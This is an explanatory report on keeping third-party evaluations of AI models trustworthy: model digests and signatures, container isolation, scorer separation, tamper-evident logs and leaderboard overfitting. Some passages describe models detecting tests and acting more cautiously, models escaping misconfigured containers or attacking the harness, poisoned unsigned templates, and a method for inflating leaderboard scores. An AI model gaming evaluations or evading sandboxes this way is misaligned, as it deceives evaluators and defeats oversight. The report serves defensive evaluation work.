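Suppose the company and the laboratory agree to test version 1.2 of a model, and a neutral host runs it. Five things could go wrong:

- An engineer at the company moves the tag "v1.2" to a newer image, which the company has also signed.
- An attacker breaks into the registry and uploads another image under that tag.
- A thief steals a signing key, or the login that gives access to one, and signs an altered image.
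- Somebody replaces the image with version 1.0, which the company signed last year.
- An authorised employee signs a model that the company has tuned to the test.

The table shows which controls would catch each problem, assuming that the laboratory received the digest from the company before the problem arose and that the host applies its rules.

| Threat | Digest fixed in advance | Signature from an approved signer | Public log that the company watches | Provenance record |
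|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved tag | Catches it | Misses it | Shows the second signature | Shows a different build |
| Compromised registry | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it, if the host requires one |
| Stolen key or login | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it afterwards | Catches it, if the thief can't forge the record |
| Old version replayed | Catches it | Misses it | Shows the date of signing | Shows an earlier build |
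| Authorised signer, model tuned to the test | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Might help, if it covers the training data |

A replayed old image from an approved signer would still pass these checks. Fotiou and colleagues argue that their fourth condition prevents the replay of old signatures, but it compares the time of the log entry with the certificate's validity period, and neither changes after signing. Kliukovkin correctly concludes that, with model signatures, an attacker who controls the storage can substitute any older version signed by the same person. To prevent this, the host needs the exact digest or a rule about which version is current.

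For a single evaluation, a digest written into the contract provides most of the protection, because it would catch the first four problems even without a signature. A signature becomes useful when the company sends new versions often, or when a regulator who was not a party to the contract wants to know who approved the image. A signature also makes it harder for the company to claim later that the laboratory tested the wrong file.

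None of the four controls reliably catches the last problem, because the cheating took place before the build and the host runs exactly the file the company approved. Only test questions the company has never seen, or an examination of how it trained the model, would address this.

### Signing the weights

Owners can also sign a model's files without putting them in an image. OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, supports a format for this. In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer announced the first full version of the signing software in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. NVIDIA has since started signing models in its public catalogue.

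The software hashes each file and signs the list of hashes. According to OpenSSF, the list covers weights, configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer. To verify a model, the recipient specifies the identity that should have signed it, because a valid signature from an unknown party is no reason to trust the model.

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* found that 76.1% of the signatures on Hugging Face, the most popular site for sharing models, were invalid.

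Even a valid signature may not cover the files that people run. Many users run a quantized model, which stores each weight in fewer bits, say four instead of sixteen, to save memory. Often a third party makes this version, and the original owner has never signed it. The third party could sign it, but Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest one could sign a version with a backdoor just as easily. The signature would show who made the file, but not whether it was a faithful conversion of the original.

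The recipient could repeat the conversion and compare the digests. Liu and Tsai checked whether this was possible for the 200 most downloaded model repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. Two had no weight file. None of the other 198 recorded the full software environment of the conversion, so none met Liu and Tsai's standard for independent verification. The files may still be reproducible, and the result is partly due to the format, which has no field for this information.

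Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that published more details. The published information wasn't enough to reproduce any of the files in the most common four-bit type. The two missing details that mattered most were the precision the third party had used for each part of the model and a compiler setting that merges a multiplication and an addition into one operation. The merged operation rounds once instead of twice, and a tiny difference in rounding can change the resulting four-bit value. With both details, they reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on one type of processor and five on another.

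They recommend requiring exact matches because a near match can hide tampering. In their tests, someone could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights before the changes stood out from harmless rounding differences, and a carefully targeted change escaped their statistical test altogether. One compiler setting made exact matches possible on all the machines they tried, with almost no loss of quality.

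A score for the sixteen-bit model doesn't automatically apply to a four-bit version that customers use. Anyone can try to repeat the conversion if the weights are public, but the owner of secret weights would have to let a neutral host do it.

### What the digest leaves out

The image may not contain the weights. Kliukovkin studied KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes. In its usual arrangement, the image contains only the software, and a helper program downloads the weights when the container starts. The admission controller has already made its decision by then. If somebody has replaced the weights in storage, the container will load the replacement even if the software's signature is valid.

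One solution is to pack the weights in an image too. Kubernetes can attach such an image to a container as a read-only folder, so the request contains a digest that an admission controller can check, although current controllers need extra configuration to find it. Kliukovkin, who wrote the KServe feature for this, measured start times using files of random data as large as real models. The first start with a 140-gigabyte file took 76 minutes, compared with 39 for an ordinary download. Later starts on the same machine took 12 seconds, compared with 41 minutes for the ordinary method, which downloaded everything again. An evaluator who restarts a model for each test would get a fixed version and save a lot of time.

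The other solution is to check the weights as they arrive. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe's helper program check them against a digest in the request and block startup if they don't match. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the time for the 140-gigabyte file, while hashing afterwards added 53%. The proposal was still under review in July 2026. Even with this check, an administrator could change the files after they are verified but before the model loads them.

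Even if the host has fixed the weights, it hasn't identified the system that a customer uses. The answers also depend on:

- the template that turns a conversation into the text the model reads
- the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the owner
- the settings for choosing among likely tokens
- the tools that the model can use
- the filters that block certain requests or answers

Suppose a filter rejects half the questions in a test of hacking skills. The same weights could score 60% without the filter and 30% with it. Both results would be correct, but readers could not tell which setup produced which score if the report gave only the digest of the weights. Verifying only the weights also leaves a model open to attack. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other supporting files that publishers often leave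 unsigned when they sign the weights. A signature over the complete release, checked when the model runs, would prevent this attack.

An image can hold many of these parts, and its digest covers the ones it holds. But whoever starts the container can usually change settings, such as the system prompt, without changing the image. Filters often run as separate services with their own versions. A laboratory would need to publish the digest of every part and the settings from the start of the run to identify what it tested. An owner who wanted customers to compare the product with what was tested would need to publish the same list for the product.

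When a model stays on the owner's servers, the laboratory has no files to hash. The model name in its request works like a tag, because the owner decides which model the name refers to, and hosted models do change. The owner could report a digest with each answer, but a dishonest owner could report the digest of the approved model while running another. In an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif notes that no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a model version. Even with such signatures, the laboratory would have to take the owner's word for which model produced each answer, but it would have a signed false statement if the owner was later caught switching models.

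## Closed ports and restricted runtimes

Checking an image's digest and signature confirms which program a host is starting, but not what the program will do once it runs. The program could send the test questions to the model's owner, look up answers online or fetch a different model. The runtime can prevent much of this, although closing ports, often the first setting people think of, prevents very little.

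### What a port setting does

A port is a numbered entry point where a program waits for connections. The company's model might receive questions on port 80, which the engineers can declare in the image with the EXPOSE instruction. But Docker's *Publishing and exposing ports* explains that Docker does not publish declared ports by default, so nobody outside the machine can connect to them.

The operator publishes a port by setting a forwarding rule when starting the container. For example, the option `-p 8080:80` forwards traffic from port 8080 on the host to port 80 in the container. Docker applies the rule to all of the host's network addresses unless the operator names one. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* calls this insecure by default, because anyone who can reach the machine can query the model. If the operator writes `-p 127.0.0.1:8080:80` instead, only programs on the host can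 connect. Before Docker 28.0.0, however, other machines on the same local network segment could still reach a port published this way.

Containers on the same network can reach all of each other's ports, even unpublished ones, according to Docker's *Bridge network driver*. If a neutral host put two companies' models on one network, each model could query the other.

None of these settings limits outgoing traffic. Docker's *Networking overview* notes that containers can reach the internet without extra configuration if the host has access. Even if the operator publishes no ports, the program can therefore send the test questions anywhere. Replies come back over the same connection, so the program could also get its answers from a stronger model or from a person at the company. This traffic would carry only the host's address, so a log kept elsewhere on the network would not show which container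 sent it.

### Three ways to limit outgoing traffic

The strictest option is to give the container no network. According to Docker's *None network driver*, the container then has only a loopback device, which lets programs inside it communicate with each other. The host has to pass in the questions and collect the answers as files. This works well if the model answers 500 fixed questions in one batch, but it is awkward if each question depends on the previous answer.

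Containers on an internal network can reach each other, but Docker drops all traffic between that network and others. The laboratory could put its test program in one container and the model in another. The containers can still reach the network's gateway address, and through it any host service listening there. Docker's "isolated" mode prevents this by giving the host no address on the network.

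Some tests need internet access. For example, a model that writes software may have to install a library. The operator can then use an outgoing allowlist, which permits connections to certain sites and blocks the rest. The operator can enforce it by adding firewall rules to a list called DOCKER-USER, which Linux applies before Docker's own rules, according to the training company KodeKloud. Such rules usually match numeric addresses, which large websites share and change, so many operators instead use a proxy that checks site names. The operator also has to restrict name lookups, because Docker by default forwards a container's lookups of outside names to the servers the host uses.

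The table compares these options with Docker's default.

| Outgoing traffic | Where test questions could leak | Where the program could look up answers | What the model could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker's default | Anywhere on the internet | Anywhere on the internet | Any system it can reach |
| Allowlist | Listed sites that accept data | Listed sites | Listed sites that act on requests |
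| Internal network | Other containers on it, and possibly the host | The same places | The same places |
| No network | The files that the host collects | Only inside its own image | Only whoever uses those files |

An allowlist is hard to get right because the same site can have both harmless uses and uses that ruin the test. Suppose the model has to fix a bug in an open-source program, and the list includes the site where the program's developers publish their code. The model could download a library there, as intended, but it might also find the developers' own fix. The score would then partly measure how well the model searches.

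Cutting off the network also has a drawback if customers use the model with web search, because the test then measures something other than the product. The result can still be useful, but the report has to state the restriction.

### Limits on what the program can do on the machine

The runtime can also restrict what a program does on the host itself. Some of these limits apply by default, and others apply only if the operator enables them.

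**Namespaces** give each container its own view of the system, including its own processes and network connections. According to Docker, a program in one container cannot see or affect processes in another, so the laboratory can keep the answer key in a separate container on the same machine. However, containers share the host's clock, and Docker blocks requests to change it. Without that block, a program might be able to interfere with its own time limit or the times in the log.

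**Resource limits** help show that an evaluation ran under its stated conditions. They can affect scores, and they are easy to misreport. Docker's *Resource constraints* explains that a container has no limits by default. If an operator sets only a memory limit of 300 megabytes, the container may also use 300 megabytes of swap, which is disk space used as memory. To rule out swap, the operator has to set a second option to the same value. A hard cap of 1.5 processors is a maximum, and a busy machine may provide less. CPU shares, a softer setting, apply only when processor time is scarce, so the same container could get far more when the machine is less busy. For comparable runs, an evaluator should set hard caps and keep other work off the machine.

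**Reduced privileges** protect the operator's other settings. Linux divides the powers of root, its administrator account, into separate capabilities. Docker gives containers only some of these and recommends removing any that the program does not need. A program that answers questions does not need to load kernel modules, mount disks or reconfigure the network. If it cannot reconfigure the network, the restrictions that the report describes are more likely to have stayed in place throughout the run. The option `--privileged` gives a container extended powers, so an evaluator should not rely on isolation in a run that used it.

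**System-call filters** limit the requests that a program can make to the kernel. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 of more than 300 types of request, and Docker describes it as "moderately protective". With fewer requests available, a program can exploit fewer kernel flaws to reach scores or logs outside its container. Docker has to keep the filter up to date, and one entry responds to a kernel flaw with a 2026 CVE number. Two hosts with different Docker versions could therefore start the same image under different filters, so a careful report gives the Docker version as well as the image's digest.

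**Read-only files** support the claim that the named model ran. Containers can write to their own file system by default, as Tenable's *5.13 Ensure that the container's root filesystem is mounted as read only* notes, so a program could save an altered copy of a file and use it instead of the original. The operator can make the file system read-only and still give the program a temporary directory in memory for files it needs while running. The program could still change the weights after loading them into memory. Restarting the container between parts of the test removes such changes, along with anything the program has stored about earlier questions.

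Running the container as **a non-root user** limits the damage if the other controls fail. A program that reached the host's files would have few rights over them, so altering the recorded answers would be harder. Docker can also treat root inside a container as an ordinary user outside it, but this feature is off by default. The Docker service normally runs as root, and Docker warns that only trusted users should control it, because anyone who does can give a container access to all the host's files. Anyone allowed to start containers on the machine could therefore also change the results.

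### Why the scorer belongs outside

These limits separate a program from what lies outside its container, but they do little to protect the files inside it. If the company's image contained the model, the answer key and the scorer (the program that compares answers with the key), the company's code could read the key. It could also write "62%" to the results file without running the model.

A safer test program runs outside the model's container. It sends in the questions one at a time and stores each answer where the model cannot access it. After 200 questions, it compares the stored answers with the answer key. If 124 match, the score is 62%. The company's code receives the questions but has no access to the key or the results file.

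The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses this separation in Inspect, its open-source evaluation software. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes how this works for agents, which are models that can use tools such as a command line. The model and Inspect both run outside the sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container. When the model's reply contains a command, Inspect sends it into the sandbox to run.

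If the model runs on its owner's servers, Inspect still has to send the questions there, even when the sandbox has no internet access.

Agents are also harder to score. The scorer usually has to run a program to find out whether an agent has repaired it. Running it in the agent's own sandbox means relying on files and tools that the agent may have changed. The laboratory can instead copy the edited source code into a new container, started from an image with a known digest, and run tests there that the agent never had access to. The new container needs the same limits as the old one because it runs code that the agent wrote.

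The scorer should also treat all output from a sandbox as untrusted text. AISI expects that agents may one day try to attack Inspect from inside the sandbox, and says it is working on defences.

### A configuration with one graphics card and one port

Suppose the neutral host runs the company's model on its graphics card, and the laboratory sends questions from its own machine. An internal network would keep the model from reaching the internet, but it would also block the laboratory. The host can solve this with its own relay, a small program connected to both the internal network and an ordinary one. Docker describes the same pattern for websites whose internal services need no outside access.

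The host could use these commands, in which the names, sizes and addresses are examples:

```
docker network create --internal \
  -o com.docker.network.bridge.gateway_mode_ipv4=isolated \
  model-net
docker network create lab-net

docker run -d --name model --network model-net \
  --gpus device=0 \
  --memory 64g --memory-swap 64g --cpus 8 --pids-limit 512 \
  --cap-drop ALL --security-opt no-new-privileges \
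  --user 1000:1000 --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  company/model@sha256:<digest>

docker run -d --name relay \
  --network name=lab-net,gw-priority=1 --network model-net \
  -p 10.0.0.5:8080:8080 \
  host/relay@sha256:<digest>
```

The model's container gets one accelerator card, eight processors and 64 gigabytes of memory without swap, and it can run at most 512 processes. It has no Linux capabilities and cannot gain any later. Docker automatically applies its default system-call filter. Only the relay has a published port, on one of the host's addresses. The host's firewall should allow only the laboratory's machine to reach that port. The relay should run under similar limits, which the example omits for brevity.

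The relay has a route to the outside, and the model shares a network with it and can reach all its ports. The relay must therefore refuse any connection that the model opens. It should only pass questions in and answers back.

The graphics card is another weak point. Programs use the card through the manufacturer's driver, part of which runs in the host's kernel, so a flaw there could expose the host. The 64-gigabyte limit covers ordinary memory but not the memory on the card. The simplest approach is to reserve the whole card for one model at a time and reset it before another company's model uses it.

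Questions can also leak through ordinary support work. If the model crashes, the company's engineers will want its logs, which may contain the questions it was answering. The host and the laboratory should agree beforehand who may read the logs and what to remove from them.

The restrictions may also reveal that a test is under way. A program could detect that it has no internet access and a read-only file system, and behave more cautiously than it would with customers, much as Volkswagen's software reduced emissions when it detected a test. The owner could write such a check into the code around the model. The host could simulate some of the missing services to make the test resemble normal use, but it could not be sure that this would prevent detection.

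The image's digest does not cover these settings. The host can publish its commands alongside the result, but if it had left out half of them, the laboratory would see little difference from its end of the relay.

### Stronger isolation

A flaw in the shared kernel could undo all the limits in this configuration. Configuration errors are also a risk. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), a study involving AISI, found that the most advanced models can break out of misconfigured containers. For riskier tests, an operator can put another barrier between the program and the host's kernel.

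| Technology | What handles the program's system calls | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel, after filtering | One kernel flaw may expose the host |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | Slower system calls, and some software does not work |
| Kata Containers | A separate kernel in a small virtual machine for each container or group | More memory and a more complicated setup |
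| Firecracker | A separate kernel in a small virtual machine with few virtual devices | Needs other software to start container images |

gVisor, which Google developed, still makes some requests to the host's kernel, but far fewer kinds than the program makes to gVisor. Kata Containers and Firecracker, which Amazon developed, rely on the processor to keep virtual machines apart. An attacker would have to get through both the virtual machine's own kernel and the software that runs the virtual machine. According to Marchand and colleagues, the largest companies that host models typically use small virtual machines or substitute kernels such as gVisor, whereas much open-source software for agents relies on ordinary Docker containers.

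gVisor and Kata Containers can both start standard images. The laboratory can therefore ask for stronger isolation without asking the company to build a new image, and the digest stays the same. Graphics cards complicate the choice. gVisor passes requests for the card on to the driver in the host's kernel, so some of the shared code remains within reach. Kata Containers can assign the whole card to the virtual machine, which then runs the driver in its own kernel. For the configuration above, that makes Kata the better choice if the host fears the company's code, provided its staff can manage the more difficult setup.

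AISI has a scheme for deciding how much isolation a test needs, which treats three questions separately:

- **Tooling:** which tools can the model use, and can it execute code?
- **Host:** how well does the sandbox protect the machine it runs on?
- **Network:** which other systems can the model reach, including the internet?

A multiple-choice test needs no tools, so the model has no direct way to act on the host. An agent that repairs software needs a command line but often doesn't need internet access. A test of hacking skills might need a network of simulated targets with no route to real ones, and a virtual machine around the whole environment.

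Inspect has a plugin for each of three kinds of sandbox. The Docker Compose plugin runs one or more containers and is the easiest to start with. The Kubernetes plugin handles more complex environments and starts or stops containers as demand changes. The third plugin works with Proxmox, software for running virtual machines, and is meant for high-risk tests. AISI built the toolkit because existing sandboxes were too restrictive. Some could execute Python code safely but did not let the agent use files or the internet. AISI has helped its American counterpart, CAISI, and the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research adopt the plugins.

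UK AISI leaves the decision about each test to the senior person responsible and the technical lead. It says its main concern at present is agents that damage infrastructure by accident, so the scheme focuses on what the model can reach and does not address who can read the test questions.

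## Counting how often a model or a test set is used

A restricted runtime limits what a model can do in one run, but anyone who dislikes the score can start another. A reader who sees only a final score of 62% cannot tell whether it came from the only attempt or the best of ten. Model owners also want to count how often their model is used, because every answer gives more data to anyone trying to copy it. Several parts of the system keep counts, but these counts measure different things.

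### Downloads, starts, requests and scored runs

Suppose the laboratory downloads the company's image once for a test of 1,000 questions. The container crashes after 300 questions, so the laboratory starts it again from the first question, and later starts it twice more to repeat the test. It scores two of the three complete runs and drops the other because its settings were wrong. The registry has counted one download, the host four starts, the relay 3,300 requests and the scorer two runs.

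| Count | Who records it | Who could alter it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image downloads | The registry | The registry's operator | Copies that people pass on directly, and repeated runs on one machine |
| Container starts | The container engine on the host | The host's administrator | Starts on other machines, and how much work each container did |
| Requests to the model | The relay or test program in front of it | Whoever runs that program | Requests to other copies, and extra questions packed into one request |
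| Scored runs | The scorer | Whoever runs the scorer | Runs that nobody scored, and scoring elsewhere with a copy of the answer key |

Docker's `save` command writes an image to a file, and another machine can load that file and start containers from it without contacting the registry, so those runs go uncounted. The owner cannot solve this with a counter inside the image, because it would reset to zero in every new container. If the container keeps its count in a file on the host's disk, the host's administrator can lower the count by restoring an older copy of the file. The program could request permission from the owner's server each time it starts, but that requires an outgoing connection, which the evaluator has blocked to protect the test questions.

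An owner worried about imitation of the model should look at the number of requests or, better, the amount of text the model has produced. Anyone judging a score needs the number of scored runs and the number of complete but unscored runs, since a laboratory could have dropped some of the unscored runs because the answers looked bad.

### Logs that reveal tampering

The host can make its records harder to falsify by linking them in a hash chain. Each entry $e_i$ might contain the time, the image's digest, the version of the test and the score. The host calculates a hash from the entry and the previous hash:

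$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

If somebody later changes the score in entry 7, $h_7$ and every hash after it change. Anyone who recorded $h_{20}$ beforehand can recalculate the chain and find that the new $h_{20}$ is different.

The chain doesn't protect the log if only the host has the hashes, because the host could change entry 7 and recalculate every later hash in a fraction of a second. The host therefore has to give the latest hash to outsiders, such as witnesses. These are independent organisations that store the last hash they saw and sign a new one only after checking that the new log extends the old one. Suppose there are five witnesses and the owner and the laboratory each insist on three signatures. Any two groups of three share at least one witness, so the host could show the two parties different logs only if at least one witness signed both.

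However, none of this reveals a run that the host never logged. A host that runs a test fifty times and logs only the best run still has a valid chain, and the witnesses will sign it. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the host assigns a number only when it writes an entry.

An omission can be detected if someone else has a record of the same event. If the laboratory sends the questions afresh for each run, it can compare the number of sets it has sent with the number of runs in the host's log. The parties can also log each run before it starts, much as medical researchers register a trial before they treat patients, so that a missing result is easy to notice. But a host that keeps copies of the model and the questions can still repeat the test in private.

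### How the possible error grows with the number of models

Even if every run is honest and every count is right, a test becomes less reliable as people use it more. A score is an estimate. If a model would answer a proportion $p$ of all questions of a certain kind correctly, its score $\hat{p}$ on $n$ of them will be a little higher or lower by luck. Hoeffding's inequality limits how likely a large error is, provided that the questions are independent random draws:

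$$\Pr(|\hat{p} - p| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

To find the 95% error bound, one sets the right-hand side to 0.05 and solves for $\varepsilon$. For 1,000 questions this gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.69}{2000}} \approx 0.043$$

or 4.3 percentage points. If the laboratory tests $k$ models, there are $k$ chances of an unlucky draw. The probability that at least one score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so the right-hand side becomes $2ke^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$ and the bound becomes

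$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2n}}$$

The bound is 6.4 points for 100 models and 8.0 for 10,000. It grows slowly because $k$ appears only inside a logarithm.

Small test sets can be reused much less. In a discussion of how to run a fair contest, Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) mention in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* that by 2024 the organisers of the ARC puzzle benchmark had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. With those numbers, the formula gives a bound of 25 points, even if each task is scored right or wrong and the entrants chose all their systems in advance.

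The formula applies only to models that nobody chose or changed in response to earlier scores on the same test, but developers usually look at a score before deciding what to try next.

### Ten points from random answers

Someone who knows nothing about the subject can use the scores to build a high-scoring submission. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe such an attack for a test with $n$ yes/no questions. A slightly stronger version has three steps:

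1. Submit $k$ lists of random answers and note their scores.
2. Reverse every answer in each list that scored below 50%, so that a list with 48% becomes one with 52%.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the lists now give.

The number of correct answers in a random list varies around $n/2$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2$, so the score varies around one half with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. After step 2 every list is at or above one half. The average distance of a normal variable from its mean is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ standard deviations, so a list's answer to any one question is now correct with probability

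$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi n}}$$

That is a tiny advantage, but step 3 adds up $k$ of them. On average, the number of correct votes for a question exceeds $k/2$ by $k/\sqrt{2\pi n}$, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k}/2$. The average lead is therefore $\sqrt{2k/(\pi n)}$ standard deviations. When this is small, the chance that the majority is right exceeds one half by the lead times the height of the normal curve at its centre, $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$:

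$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}} = \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

With 100 submissions and 1,000 questions, the combined list gains 10 points. It scores about 60% but would still get 50% on new questions. Keeping the highest-scoring of the 100 random lists would have gained about 4 points, which is within the formula's 6.4-point bound for models fixed in advance. The combined list exceeds that bound because the attacker built it from the scores.

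Blum and Hardt discard the lists that score below half instead of reversing them, which leaves about half the votes and lowers the gain to roughly 7 points. They prove that the gain grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, without giving the constant. Their proof also covers rounded scores that are accurate to within $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 3.2 points for 1,000 questions. Publishing only whole percentages would therefore not protect a host from this attack.

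An owner could carry out this attack on a neutral host without ever seeing a question. Each of 100 images would hash the question with a different secret number and answer "yes" if the result was even. The final image would contain all 100 numbers and take the majority answer. Every image could have a valid signature and run without network access, since the owner needs only the scores.

Few developers would do this deliberately, and ordinary tuning seems to do less damage. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Teams could see their scores on the public leaderboard during the contest, but the leading teams' public scores differed from their scores on separate private data by no more than chance would explain. One contest can't show that tuning is always harmless, and its entrants had less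 at stake than a company launching a product.

### Releasing fewer scores

The host can limit this kind of overfitting by revealing less about each result. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a method called Thresholdout, or the reusable holdout. The developer has full access to one dataset, and the host keeps a second one, the holdout, secret. For each submission, the host compares the average scores on the two:

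- If they differ by less than a threshold, the host reports the score on the developer's own data. The developer learns only that the two agree.
- If they differ by more, the host reports the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget $B$. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

The host also adds noise to the threshold, so that a developer can't work out the holdout score by submitting models near the boundary. With probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer to $m$ queries is within $\tau$ of the truth until the budget runs out, provided that the holdout contains enough items. The number required grows in proportion to

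$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2} \cdot \min\left\{B, \sqrt{B \ln\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}}\right\}$$

The fraction is roughly what the host would need for $m$ models fixed in advance, and the rest accounts for developers reacting to the answers. Queries that agree with the developer's own data add little to the requirement, since $m$ appears only inside logarithms, but queries that reveal overfitting add a lot.

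To test Thresholdout, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 random attributes and random yes/no labels, so that no classifier could be right more than half the time. They split 20,000 examples equally into training data and a holdout, and kept up to 500 attributes that happened to correlate with the labels in both. An ordinary holdout put the resulting classifier's accuracy at over 63%, while Thresholdout's estimates stayed close to 50%.

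The experiment used much looser settings than the proof requires. With the proof's constants, a host would need about 14 million test items to answer 100 queries with a budget of ten, to within 10 points and with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use. A laboratory with 1,000 questions could still use the method, but would have to rely on experiments like this one instead of the theorem.

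Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and needs no second dataset. The host remembers each participant's best score so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a fixed margin $\eta$, the host publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old one.

A score can rise by $\eta$ at most about $1/\eta$ times before it reaches 100%, so a participant gets few pieces of new information, however often they submit. This limits the number of strategies that the proof has to consider, and Hoeffding's inequality then covers them all. With a suitable margin, the error in the best score after $k$ submissions is at most of the order

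$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with $\sqrt{k/n}$. For large numbers of submissions that is a huge improvement, but with 1,000 questions and 100 submissions the full formula guarantees only that the best score is within about 33 points of the truth.

The Ladder did far better in tests. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets the margin automatically and attacked it with random submissions to a leaderboard based on 4,000 labels. The error was no larger than expected from the luckiest random submission. When they applied the same version to the photo contest, the ranking hardly changed, and the few swaps among the top ten were not statistically significant.

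The Ladder suits contests better than safety evaluations. It guarantees an accurate estimate only of the best result so far, and a submission that does worse gets no score of its own. A regulator who wants to know how much each version of a model helps with cyberattacks would need those scores.

Both methods also require the host to know who is submitting. A developer with ten accounts gets ten separate ladders and can combine the feedback from all of them. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed to keep the error at a given level grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. Cioppa and colleagues quote the organisers of ToothFairy2, a dental imaging contest, who found accounts with identical scores on many test cases, suspected that one group was behind them, and removed the duplicates.

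A host can do without much of this theory by using each question less often. The US Food and Drug Administration made similar recommendations in 2022 for software that helps radiologists, according to *Anforderungen an die Qualitätssicherung von KI-Modellen für die Lungenkrebs-Früherkennung* (Hahn, May and colleagues, 2025), a German position paper on lung cancer screening. The testing body should draw cases at random from a larger collection, limit how often it uses each one, and release only summary results. It should also log who had access to the data, the test conditions and the results. Counting uses per case is more precise than counting runs, because a case that appears in every random draw loses its value as a test sooner than one that appears once. The drawback is the cost of building a collection large enough to draw from.

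### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Limits on test-set use don't help readers if a developer can hide its failed attempts. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could test many variants there in private and publish the score of only one. Between January and March 2025 they identified 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had 43 if variants on the separate leaderboard for models that handle images are included. They found none from academic laboratories.

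The researchers acknowledge that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operator. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not unusual. But a company that published only the higher score would have gained from luck alone. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

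Real variants also differ in quality, which gives a company more to choose from. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated choosing the best of many variants, but their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 50 points for 20 variants in the text and about 100 points for ten in a summary box.

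Companies also gain data from private variants, because they receive the questions that visitors ask their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2%. When they raised the share of such data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. They recommend that the operator publish every score permanently and limit the number of variants, for example to three per company at a time.

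The operator, LMArena (now called Arena), replied that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that the company can still choose which model to release after seeing all the scores. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena argued that selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had received 2,000 fresh votes. It also said that its policy would state that every company may test several variants. It disputed other claims in the paper, including, according to The Decoder, that submitting several variants automatically gives an advantage.

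The argument about fresh votes is right about luck, because new votes would bring two identical copies back to the same score. But they would not correct for choosing a variant that happens to suit this leaderboard's voters and is no better elsewhere, and they don't show readers how many variants the company tried. LMArena has recorded changes to its methods in a public changelog since September 2025, but the changelog does not include a count of private tests. The promised label also applies only above ten variants, although the best of ten identical copies would still start about 15 points too high.

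## Evaluation services that run submitted containers

Organisers of research contests ran participants' programs on hidden data long before anyone needed to test secret language models. MIREX, an annual contest for software that analyses music, began in 2005. Copyright prevented the organisers from distributing the recordings, so participants uploaded their programs and the principal organiser ran them by hand. *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (Hanbury, Müller and colleagues, 2018) describes MIREX and nine other contests, mostly as they stood in 2015.

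Most organisers at that time still sent the test data to participants, who ran their own programs and returned the answers. In evaluation as a service, participants instead submit their programs to be run where the data are kept. Hanbury and colleagues recommend it for data that are too large to send, too private to release or constantly changing.

### TIRA's disposable copies

TIRA is a platform that has run contests in text analysis since 2012. It gives each participant a virtual machine, and a test has five steps:

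1. The participant logs in remotely, installs a program and tries it on public training data.
2. When the program is ready, TIRA copies the whole virtual machine into a separate environment with no internet access.
3. The copy runs the program on the secret test data.
4. TIRA saves the program's output and deletes the copy, along with anything the program stored on its disk.
5. Another virtual machine, which the organiser has set up, calculates the score.

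Participants can always log in to the original machine but never to the copy that had access to the test data. A program could still write test questions into its output, so the organiser has to check that output before anyone else sees it. Hanbury and colleagues write that organisers "need not worry about the data leaking", but this is a claim about the design, not the result of an experiment in which somebody tried to extract the data.

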